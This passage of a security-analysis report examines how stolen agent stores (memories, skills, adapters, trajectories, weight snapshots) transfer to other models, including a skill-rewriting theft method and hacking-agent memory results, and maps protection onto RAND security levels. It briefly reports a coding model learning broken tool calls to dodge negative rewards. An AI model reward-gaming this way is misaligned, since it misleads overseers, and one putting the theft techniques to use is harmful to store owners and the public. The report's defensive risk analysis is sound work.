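The way the tasks were chosen makes that gap look larger than it would usually be. The researchers chose 20 tasks from SkillsBench because the stronger agent succeeded at them and the weaker one failed with the same skills. They then made 29 variations of each task for the test. The result shows that a large execution gap can exist, but it doesn't show how common such a gap is.

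Other results suggest that skills often help a different model substantially. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 developed skills for SkillsBench tasks that raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with these skills, compared with 69.8% with skills it had developed itself. Even on the tasks that Lyu and colleagues chose, the size of the gap depended on which model used the skills. A second weak agent, running Gemma 4-31B, improved from 14.94% to 35.59% with near-exact copies of the skills, about twice the gain of the Qwen agent.

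For example, one task required the agent to compare the ups and downs of two economic series. The skill's instructions were to clean the data, adjust for inflation, separate the short-term cycles from the trend and calculate how closely they moved together. But the source table gave the year only beside the first quarter and left it blank for the other three. The stronger agent filled in the year and checked that the dates lined up. The weaker agent got the dates wrong, so every later step used misaligned data. The skill's author hadn't thought to explain how to read the table, which the stronger agent could do without instructions.

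### Closing the gap by rewriting the skills

A thief can rewrite a skill to suit a weaker agent. Lyu and colleagues' method, CapaTheft, does this without changing the agent's model, harness or tools. It uses one successful run by the stronger agent, as an ordinary customer would see it, to work out what the weaker agent is failing to do. A helper model then adds the missing steps and checks to the skill. In the economics example, it added instructions for carrying the year forward and a check that each year had four quarters.

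On the test variations, which played no part in the rewriting, the effect was very large:

| Agent | Skills | Success (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenHands | None | 21.13 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenHands | Codex's real skills | 30.64 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenHands | Rewritten skills | 72.80 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Codex's real skills | 80.44 | 100 |

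Across all eight pairings of four stronger agents with two weaker ones, the weaker agent's success rate with rewritten skills ranged from 70.77% to 83.72%. The weaker agent did better than the stronger one in five pairings, but the comparison favours it because its skills were tuned to these tasks while the stronger agent used the originals. The variations also kept the same workflow as the task used for rewriting, so the weaker agent had learned to do 20 specific jobs rather than become as capable as Codex in general.

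The helper model's own knowledge doesn't seem to explain the result. On five of the harder tasks, the helper, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded only 28.29% of the time without skills, while the weaker agent reached 71.27% with the skills it had rewritten. Two other helper models produced similar results.

Watching the stronger agent was important but accounted for only part of the improvement. On the same five tasks, the weaker agent scored 7.01% with no skills, 43.28% when the helper worked only from the weaker agent's failures, and 71.27% when the helper could also see a successful run. More than half of the gain came without watching the stronger agent, so a thief who has copied a skill library but never used the original service could still adapt it to some extent.

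Once rewritten, the skills also worked with a different model and agent framework. On five other tasks, the Qwen agent scored 79.07% with them. Gemma scored 72.23% with the same skills in OpenHands and 83.33% in Claude Code. Lyu and colleagues estimate that rewriting cost about $6 in fees for the helper model and took about an hour per task.

An owner who tests a skill on a weaker model and sees little improvement should treat the result as the minimum a thief would gain, because the test measures the skill before the thief has made any changes.

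### Which contents travel

Facts and explicit rules transfer best between models, because the receiving model only has to recognize that they apply and act on them. The banking stores contained many of these and helped both the weaker and the stronger model. Explicit checks, such as confirming that a year has four quarters, also transfer well.

Checks and working routines also made up most of what transferred between different kinds of coding work. Kim and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5-mini failed on its own but solved with memories from other benchmarks, and had GPT-5 classify what had helped. Algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most came from advice such as inspecting files before editing them, matching the required output format and writing a quick test when the official ones are unavailable. In one case, advice about quick tests, learned from short programming puzzles,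 helped the agent repair a database function in Django, a large web framework. Such advice doesn't depend on the model, since all coding agents use the same programming languages and command lines.

Finished code can also work well in another model, since that model doesn't have to work out the steps again. In *SkillCraft* (2026), Claude turned sequences of tool calls into skills that an agent could run with a single command. Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models all succeeded every time with these skills, although the test included only eight tasks.

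Low-level instructions are less dependable. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that copied commands from the log of an earlier machine-learning task and ran into an error because the details didn't fit the new task. Workarounds written by a weaker model can also make a stronger one perform worse. In *WikiSkill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use only single-line Python commands, which helped it avoid mistakes. The same advice held back Gemini 3.5 Flash, which could have written a complete script.

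A model using a skill must rely on its own ability for anything the skill doesn't spell out, such as interpreting an ambiguous table, noticing that a result looks wrong or recovering from an error that the skill's author didn't foresee. Stronger models can handle these steps themselves, but they may also benefit less from the skill. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested one spreadsheet skill on six models and found gains ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. A skill drawn from a weaker model's experience lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

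The strength of the model that built a store is a poor predictor of how well the store will transfer. In *SkillGen* (2026), 42% of the 120 transfers between models produced a gain of more than 5 points, and 30% reduced performance. On one of its benchmarks, the skills that transferred best on average were written by Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models in common use. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that weaker models' runs could produce more transferable skills than stronger models' runs. Skills that drew on several models' runs did best, at 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model. A thief with stores from several agents might therefore gain more from combining them than from using the best one alone.

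An evaluator should test a sensitive store with at least one model weaker than the owner's and one stronger, then repeat the test after giving someone a fixed amount of time to rewrite the contents for each model. The weaker model's results show how much of the ability is written down in the store, and the stronger model may succeed with entries that the owner's agent could never use.

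## Moving weight changes and experience records into another model

Any language model can at least read a stolen memory or skill, because both are text. A weight change is a set of numbers that suits one model, so another model may be unable to load it, or may load it and perform worse. Experience records are text too, but a thief has to train a model on them to get their full value.

### How an adapter stores a change

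A language model's layers consist mostly of large grids of weights, called matrices. A layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a matrix W. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds a correction ΔW, so the layer computes (W + ΔW)h.

A full-size correction would need as many numbers as W itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter, stores two thin matrices and multiplies them together:

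ΔW = BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, which developers keep small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16:

- W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many.

A rank of 16 limits the correction to 16 independent directions, which is often enough to teach a model one kind of task. A rank-16 adapter for the whole of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) used in *Heirloom*, takes up 35 megabytes. When developers retrain all the weights, the difference from the original takes up much more space. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) compressed this difference to about 2.97 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model, roughly a fifth of the size of the full model.

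### Why an adapter needs its own base model

Chen and colleagues studied what happens to a phone user's personal adapter when the base model changes. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24, three-quarters of which use a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. As a result, many of the adapter's matrices have no matching part of the right shape in the new model.

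Matching shapes aren't enough either, because training fits B and A to the old model's activations, and a retrained model produces different ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same layout. Accuracy in predicting which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film fell from 58.9% to 51.6%. The new model scored 44.5% with an adapter that had no personal training, so about half of the gain from personal training remained. *ReLoRA* (2026) also found that old adapters performed worse on later versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

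A thief therefore needs to know exactly which base model an adapter belongs to. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 public adapters from searches for two model families, and only 6 passed its checks for the base model it had specified. The most common problem was that the adapter belonged to a different base model, sometimes only a neighbouring version.

The thief also needs a copy of that base, so an adapter for a secret model is of little use to someone who can't run the model. An adapter for a public model works at full strength immediately. Some commercial products are built on public models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, so the valuable part to steal is Cursor's additional training. Someone who copied only the difference between the two sets of weights could add it to Kimi K2.5 and have all of Composer 2.5.

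### Converting the numbers

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for converting adapters directly from one base model to another. It finds the main directions in each pair of corresponding matrices in the two models, aligns them, and re-expresses the adapter's correction in the new model's directions. The method needs no training data and takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

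They tested it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of about 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using four multiple-choice tests. They report an average relative improvement of 0.848% with converted adapters and 0.976% with adapters trained directly on the new model. But the 16 results they list average 0.67% and 1.32%, which would mean conversion kept only about half the gain. Most of that gap came from two results. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible continuations, direct training improved Llama's score by 7.7% and the converted adapter improved it by 0.2%. Even direct training gained very little on most of these tests, so they can't show whether a substantial ability would survive conversion.

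A converted adapter can also make the new model much worse. Chen and colleagues used another published method, LoRASuite, to move film-tagging adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini scored 26.3% with no adapter and 8.9% with the converted one. Further training on 100 labelled examples only brought it back to 26.2%. The team had to write their own version of LoRASuite because the published code didn't support these models, which may partly explain the poor results.

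*GRAFT* (2026) uses an adapter from another model as a starting point for further training. This training requires examples of the task, and a thief with enough examples might not need the adapter.

### Using the old model as a teacher

A thief who can run the original base model with its adapter can copy its behaviour instead of its numbers. This is called distillation, and Chen and colleagues do it in two steps:

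1. Run the old model with its adapter on a set of prompts, and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. Train a new adapter on the new model until it gives similar probabilities.

The two models only have to share a list of answers, so their layers and vocabularies can differ. The table shows film-tagging accuracy (%) across three upgrades.

| Upgrade | Old model with personal adapter | New model without personal training | Distilled on the user's old inputs | Distilled on public prompts |
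|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3 | 38.9 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 55.1 |

The last column is closest to a thief's position because it requires nothing from the user except the adapter. Distillation on public prompts kept between 86% and 97% of the personal gain. That gain clearly came from the personal adapter, since a teacher without it produced scores of only 43% to 44%. However, choosing one of 15 tags is much simpler than an agent's work, and longer tasks may not transfer as well.

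### Adding a weight difference to another version

When two base models are close relatives, simply adding the weight changes from one to the other can work surprisingly well. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the plain Llama 3.1 8B from those of the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to the plain Llama 3.0 8B, with no further training. The last column, the share kept, is calculated from their scores.

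| Test | Gain on Llama 3.1 (points) | Gain after the move to Llama 3.0 (points) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 44.1 | 42.1 | 95 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.9 | 27.2 | 91 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.0 | 27.4 | 88 |
| School science (ARC) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 72 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 54 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 9.4 | 3.6 | 38 |

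The gains in mathematics and instruction following transferred almost fully, but much less of the gain transferred on the two tests that depend most on advanced or broad knowledge. Instruction training may mostly bring out abilities that both base models already have. If so, a weight change that contains new knowledge could be harder to transfer.

The method fails when the models are too far apart. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics data and transferred the resulting weight changes between them. The fourth checkpoint scored 64.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from the fifth checkpoint raised its score to 72.9%, close to the 75.7% the fourth reached when fine-tuned directly. Adding those from the first checkpoint instead lowered the score to 27.5%.

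Models from different families are probably even further apart. *ZipLLM* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differ only slightly from their base, while Mistral models differ from it much more. Simply adding weight changes to another model also requires matching layers. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing layers or repeating the last one when the models have different numbers of layers.

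### Turning an adapter back into text

A thief could also try to avoid having to match weights by writing down what an adapter has learned. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) had a Claude agent run a model with and without its adapter, look for differences in behaviour and write a skill to reproduce them. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Qwen2.5-7B won 25.4% of games without the adapter and 81.3% with it. With the written skills instead, it won 58.1% on average, recovering 58% of the adapter's gain. One of these skills also raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which can't load the adapter, from 5.2% to 54.5%.

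This is weak evidence of a successful theft, because the agent could evidently work out most of the household advice for itself. In a control, skills that it wrote after studying an adapter for an unrelated task did nearly as well, at 52.1%. When the agent could revise its skills according to how many practice games it won with them, it reached 65.3% with the adapter and 67.3% without it.

The adapter did matter when its lessons were impossible to guess. In a task that involved rewriting commands for Docker, a program for running software in isolation, the correct output followed arbitrary conventions. Skills from the real adapter produced an exact match 21.2% of the time, while skills from the wrong one never did. Owners therefore have the most reason to worry about adapters that contain unusual procedures or private conventions.

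Some developers convert skills into adapters to save space in the working text. If they train the adapter to recite the skill, a thief may be able to recover the text from it. Swadha and colleagues recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in 41 skills from rank-64 adapters trained this way. The same method recovered 1% to 2% from adapters trained only on the answers the skills produced.

### Training another model on experience records

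In reinforcement learning, an experience record traditionally has four parts, written (s, a, r, s′):

- s is the state, meaning what the agent could observe. For example, a project's tests have failed because a database isn't running.
- a is the action the agent took, such as starting the database and running the tests again.
- r is the reward, perhaps 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
- s′ is the next state, here the output of the second test run.

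Language-model agents often keep the full text of a task instead, with every action and result in order and a single verdict at the end. Such a log is called a trajectory.

The simplest way to use trajectories is to train a model to imitate them. At each step t, the model reads everything up to that point, and training makes the original agent's action aₜ more likely by reducing the loss:

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | all the text before aₜ)

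The sum usually covers only the agent's own output, not the results its tools returned. The formula does not depend on the original agent's weights. The new model splits the text into its own tokens and can have any number or type of layers.

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on about 3,700 successful trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which are models of a different design. Its score on SWE-Bench-Verified rose from 4.0% to 30.0%. The trajectories came from fixing bugs in other projects, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorising answers. It could barely work as an agent before the training, so part of the gain may come from learning to use the tools properly.

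More data doesn't always help. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with 32,161 successful trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B and used them to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from a different developer.

| Training data for GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-Bench-Verified (%) | SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 11.2 |
| All 32,161 trajectories | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| A random 10% | 39.6 | 10.8 |
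| A selected 10% | 51.4 | 27.0 |

The selection favoured runs in which the agent examined the code before editing it, tested the result and avoided repeating itself. A language model then rated each stretch of the chosen runs, and the model being trained learned to imitate only the higher-rated stretches. A thief might find this hard to copy, because the ratings relied on the correct solution to each problem.

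### What a thief needs besides the records

Stealing trajectories saves the thief the cost of producing them. Liang and colleagues had to test 102,582 code changes to obtain 2,308 usable tasks, then pay for the stronger models to attempt them. But the thief still needs:

- **Compute:** Liang and colleagues trained on eight A100s, which are data-centre chips. That is affordable for a company or a well-funded criminal group, and far less than training a leading model from scratch.
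- **A capable base model:** with the same trajectories, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder reached only 17.4%, compared with 30.0% for the 14-billion-weight version.
- **A training method:** the thief has to choose which runs to imitate and how long to train. Training on another agent's actions can also damage what a model already knows. Hou and colleagues note that it tends to cause more forgetting than training on the model's own attempts.

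There may be little reason to steal records of ordinary programming, because companies can generate their own or use public collections, as Zheng and colleagues did. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2, to train two other models. Records of rare, dangerous or expensive work can't be replaced in these ways.

### How a stolen snapshot ages

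A full copy of a model that learns during use includes everything the model has learned so far and works immediately, without conversion. But the copy doesn't get updates from experience the owner collects later. Composer can get new weights every five hours, so a stolen copy could be a version behind by the end of the day.

No published study seems to have measured how quickly such a copy loses value. Composer's updates brought only modest gains in live tests, which suggests that a thief who missed a few of them would lose little. Newer versions also aren't always better in every respect. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Composer at one point learned to make broken tool calls because this avoided negative rewards.

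An old copy may even retain abilities the owner's model has since lost. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model learned several batches of facts one after another. After five later updates, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch, compared with 84.8% when each update also replayed some of the earlier material. A thief who keeps training a stolen model could have the same problem, so the owner's replay buffer is worth protecting along with the weights.

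Ageing matters most when the model has learned about things that change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a speculative essay, describes how companies might pay for models that train continually on their code, internal documents and staff messages. A stolen copy would reveal a great deal about the company at the time of the theft, but would become less reliable as the company's plans and software changed. Knowledge of particular security flaws also loses value as software makers fix them.

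Ageing matters much less for stable methods, such as a laboratory technique or a general approach to finding software flaws. It also doesn't protect against someone who needs the ability only once. For most of the dangers of proliferation, an owner should assume that a stolen snapshot will stay useful for as long as the thief needs it.

The table compares the four kinds of store, with weight changes divided according to what the thief has copied.

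| Store | What the thief must already have | Work needed | What is lost in the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A model that can apply the notes, and a way to search them | Little to begin with; removing bad entries and rewriting others can help | Habits and shortcuts that suit only the original model; any separate record of which entries worked |
| Skills | A model that can follow the steps, and any software the scripts require | Copying the folder; rewriting for a weaker model | Whatever the original model could do without instructions |
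| Experience records | A capable base model, compute and a training method | Choosing good runs and training on them | Possibly most of the benefit if the selection is poor, and some of the new model's existing abilities |
| Weight changes: an adapter or difference | The same base model, or a close relative | None on the same base; distillation, conversion or further training on another | Nothing on the same base; anything from a little to the entire gain on another |
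| Weight changes: a full snapshot | Hardware that can run the model | Almost none | The owner's later experience |

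## Deciding which stores need strong protection

Strong security is expensive and makes a store harder for its owner to use, so few organisations could apply it to everything their agents write down. To limit proliferation, a store needs strong protection if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does the store raise success on a dangerous task?
2. Does it do so for models an adversary can already run?
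3. Is its content hard to find or rebuild?

A single "no" means that ordinary company security is enough for this purpose, though privacy or commercial value may justify more.

### Answering the three questions

To find out whether a store helps with dangerous tasks, its owner has to measure the uplift it provides in a controlled setting. That takes specialist staff and secure facilities, so it makes sense to read a sample of the entries first. An expert should be able to rule out a library of spreadsheet skills without any test. A store that shows no uplift may still contain secrets, so someone has to read it too.

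The owner then repeats the test with models an adversary could use, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. A store that only a leading model can use today may therefore be usable by an open-weight model within a year.

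Commercial models count too, although their providers can refuse to help. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) lost some early trials of a hacking agent to such refusals in *Big Enough to Break Out*, until Anthropic approved their access. The open-weight model they ran on university computers had no such restriction.

If a store helps only a secret model, securing that model's weights already provides most of the protection the store needs. The owner should still repeat the test whenever a better open-weight model comes out.

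Finally, the owner needs to know what an adversary could manage without stealing anything. One way to find out is to give a capable team the same model, public sources and a fixed budget, and see how close they get:

Advantage from theft = (adversary's agent with the store) − (adversary's agent with the best substitute it could get)

Suppose an open-weight model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time on its own and 40% with a stolen store, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If a week of work with public material gets the model to 35%, stealing the store adds 5 points and saves a week's work. If public material only gets it to 12%, stealing the store adds 28 points.

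Hacking skills may be cheaper to rebuild than most other skills, because an agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and learn from the result. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a 40% improvement in cyber performance from eight hours on a GPU, for under $36. The methods relied on self-improvement and needed no expert knowledge.

When an answer remains uncertain and the possible harm is severe, it is safer to treat it as "yes", because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Answers can also become outdated, since an agent may add something sensitive to a store the day after its owner checks it.

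### Systems gain and asset gain

Governments and developers mostly manage dangerous abilities by testing a model before its release. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that this testing misses improvements from sources other than the model itself. Two of the sources they describe apply to stores.

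Systems gain comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of cooperating agents or fine-tuning for a narrow use. The main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Another is the system a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Systems like these often cost little compared with training a model, and once people know how to build one, the method spreads freely.

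Asset gain comes from combining a model with restricted assets that its developers and testers didn't have. These could be government expertise in nuclear physics or stealth technology, specialised hardware, or classified data such as undisclosed software flaws and information on non-public pathogens. The gain is hard to estimate because outsiders can't examine the assets. It could be large, since Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

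Most skills and memories would count as systems gain. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning through weight changes separately, as a problem that may grow in the coming years. But any store can become a restricted asset without anyone deciding it should, if restricted material gets into it. An agent that works with undisclosed flaws may save the details in its notes, which may be on a less secure machine than the original files.

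Goemans and colleagues consider asset gain a problem only for the few actors who hold such assets, which is true only as long as nobody steals them. An owner should therefore find out where every agent with access to restricted material saves its notes and logs, and give those places the same protection as the original material.

### The case for concentrating on the model

The opposing view is that the base model is still the main limit on what an agent can do, and that most stores add little. On this view, effort spent guarding notes and skills would be better spent guarding weights. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this argument, noting that developers demonstrated Big Sleep and other well-known agent systems with models at or near the frontier.

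Leading models also need little human help. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Claude Code carried out complex cyber tasks from simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck. Some of these tasks had been too hard even for fairly technical people using the chatbots of 2025.

Specialised knowledge can make an agent worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses). Three of the six agents with knowledge bases scored significantly higher without them. One rose from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. The agents had retrieved material that didn't match the target, which misdirected their attacks. Two general coding agents with minimal prompts scored 72 and 69, higher than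 most of the purpose-built systems.

Skills have shown similarly weak results. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of a hacking-contest agent whose documentation ranged from 591 to 36,001 tokens, and found that the extra documentation barely helped. Chacko and colleagues' null result, mentioned earlier, has much the same explanation and may come from the same experiment, so the two should not be counted as independent evidence.

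Better models may also make existing stores obsolete. *The Agent Is Not the Scanner*, a post on shad0wmazt3r's personal blog, reports tests of 11 models on security tasks. Models that scored higher without skills tended to gain less from them (a correlation of −0.81). This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that stronger models already know much of what a skill contains. If downloadable models are only months behind the frontier, a thief could wait for the next downloadable model instead of stealing a store.

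### What memory has added to hacking agents

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on both sides. It describes a system that finds and exploits software flaws, with a memory that holds patterns of flaws, general strategies and specific technical steps. The table shows the system's success rate (%) on three sets of exploitation tasks.

| Model | Memory | CyBench | BountyBench | CyberGym |
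|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 31.8 | 32.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 50.0 | 40.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 59.1 | 60.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 63.7 | 65.0 | 37.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory beat the smaller Flash model with memory on all three benchmarks, which supports the view that the model matters most. But adding memory to Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its results more than upgrading to Gemini 3 Pro did. On CyberGym, memory added 8.9 points and the upgrade added 5.8. For someone who can't switch models, a store like this could improve performance as much as the next generation of the model would.

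A thief might not have needed to steal this memory, however, because an agent could have learned much of the same material from practice. He and colleagues had started the memory off with material from security databases and human experts. When they ran the agent on CyberGym with an empty memory instead, it learned from its own attempts and gradually closed most of the performance gap.

Lovelace and colleagues found no benefit from memory, but they did not test a stolen store. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three practice machines in every trial they counted, with or without the added memory. The memory began each trial empty and held only the agent's notes on that one machine. The agent never lost track of its earlier findings, so it did not need the notes.

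In Lovelace and colleagues' runs on a longer target, Claude Opus 5 failed three times without the added memory. It kept examining the same services from different angles, but it wasn't redoing work it had forgotten. They suspect that planning limited the agent. If so, a store of facts would have helped little, but a store of guidance on which line of attack to pursue might have helped a lot.

Peng and colleagues did find that tested, working demonstrations of how to exploit specific known flaws helped consistently. In about 57% of attempts on a target with a publicly known flaw, the agent identified the right flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack. A store that contains the working attack supplies that missing step.

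The opposing view is probably right about most stores. General advice on hacking adds little to a good model, and an adversary can rebuild much of it with little effort. The view is weaker for stores that contain specific information no model has seen. The argument that the base model is the main limit is also weak if adversaries already have a good one. Goemans and colleagues similarly reply that even if the most extreme abilities still require a frontier model, more people can do dangerous things as the models available to everyone improve.

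### Evidence from biology

There is less evidence for biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on three tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent outperformed the median human expert on every task. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented protocols were enough, and worse on a task that required novel reasoning. This suggests that a store of published protocols would add little, and that a sensitive store would be valuable for its unpublished contents.

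Some laboratory agents already build up skills. *BioAgent* (2026) describes an agent that identifies which steps of a protocol it can't yet perform, acquires the skills they require and reuses them, but leaves wider tests of reuse across protocols to future work. The agents in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) also learn skills as they work. Neither description includes an estimate of how much a stolen skill library would help someone else.

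Text can also teach only part of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with novices, points out that written benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skill and unwritten know-how needed to carry out a protocol. Lacking that skill may hold back a person at the bench more than lacking the instructions. A robot's skill library could reduce this obstacle because it contains some of the steps that people normally learn by practice.

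### Three examples

#### A customer-service memory

A bank's support agents might build a memory from thousands of conversations, covering refund rules, the order in which to call internal tools and the exceptions that staff have approved. The banking experiment described earlier showed that another model can make good use of a store like this. But knowing how to process a refund doesn't help anyone carry out a dangerous task, so the procedure ends at the first question.

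The bank should still check the memory for entries that don't belong there. An agent may have saved a customer's password, or a way to get past an identity check. The bank should delete such entries rather than lock down the whole memory. It still has good reason to protect the remaining entries for privacy and against fraud, but not to prevent proliferation.

#### A collection of undisclosed software flaws

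A security company's agent might find flaws in widely used software and record them, with working demonstrations, before the makers release fixes. This store would clearly help someone attack the software. Almost any model could use it because the hardest work is already done, and a skilled person could use it without a model.

It is less certain whether an adversary could rebuild the collection. Other agents may find the same flaws, and this becomes more likely as models improve. But they would have to search without knowing where to look, while a thief would get the whole collection at once. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes until the flaws are fixed.

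Some entries are also more dangerous than others. A description of a flaw is less useful to an attacker than a working demonstration, so the company could store the two separately and let fewer agents see the demonstrations. The best protection is to get the software fixed. Once most users have installed the fix, which may take a long time, the company can move the entry to ordinary storage or delete it.

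#### A restricted laboratory protocol

Suppose a laboratory agent keeps a skill for a procedure whose details the institution doesn't publish because someone could misuse them. The agent has improved the skill over many experiments, adding notes on what went wrong and how to correct it.

The first question, whether the skill raises the chance of success, is hard to answer here because the answer depends on the user's equipment and training, and a realistic test could be dangerous. An evaluator could instead ask experts to compare the skill with published protocols and identify any details the protocols lack that a competent person would need to succeed. If published sources already contain everything important, the skill needs no special treatment.

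If they don't, the case for strong protection is considerable. Any capable model or trained biologist can read the instructions. Rebuilding them would require slow, expensive experiments, whereas a hacking agent could try again in seconds. The instructions also won't expire the way a software flaw does. Since a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm, the institution should protect both the skill and the experiment logs while the answer to the first question remains uncertain.

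### RAND's five security levels

Once the owner of a store decides that it needs strong protection, they have to decide how strong. The usual reference is RAND's five-level scale for securing model weights, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the security needed to stop a particular class of attacker.

RAND limited that work to weights partly because they are valuable to a thief and partly because they are easier to secure than a model's design, which many employees need to know and one person could remember.

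*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scale. Algorithmic insights are new techniques, methods and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. Because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the information so that no one person or break-in exposes all of it. The table combines the attackers on RAND's scale with the separation that the paper recommends for insights.

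| Level | Attacker to stop | Attacker's approximate resources | How the owner separates insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 | No formal separation |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Named compartments, with software enforcing who can enter each one |
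| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for years, with up to $1 billion | Physically isolated facilities, with staff limited to one of the most sensitive compartments |

The insight levels build on the weight levels, so level 3 for insights includes the level 3 measures for weights. An organisation can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

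Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 begins to restrict how people work, for example by banning personal devices for AI research. Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. This would seriously restrict the use of an agent's store, because the agent has to load the contents into a model to use them. The owner would need to run the model in its own secure environment, which might mean using a weaker model. At level 5, staff can't work remotely on protected insights, and the owner restricts staff travel.

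Few organisations could soon reach level 5, the top of the scale. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes a project to develop a standard for that level, current best practice among leading AI developers falls short of it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights deserve protection, and the three questions are one way to decide this for stores. Level 2 would probably suit the customer-service memory. The undisclosed flaws and the restricted protocol would interest foreign intelligence agencies, which suggests level 4. A small security company or university laboratory is unlikely to reach level 4 alone, but it could still aim for level 3, keep as little as possible in the store and delete entries as soon as it no longer needs them.

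### Which stores the RAND levels cover

The 2024 report covers the learned weights of frontier models and leaves out training data and source code. The 2026 report covers harnesses, prompting methods, retrieval and techniques for training adapters, but excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public. Neither report is specifically about agents' stores, so the table shows how their definitions apply to each kind of store.

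| Store | Levels for weights (2024) | Levels for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Not covered | The retrieval method is covered; the contents are unclear |
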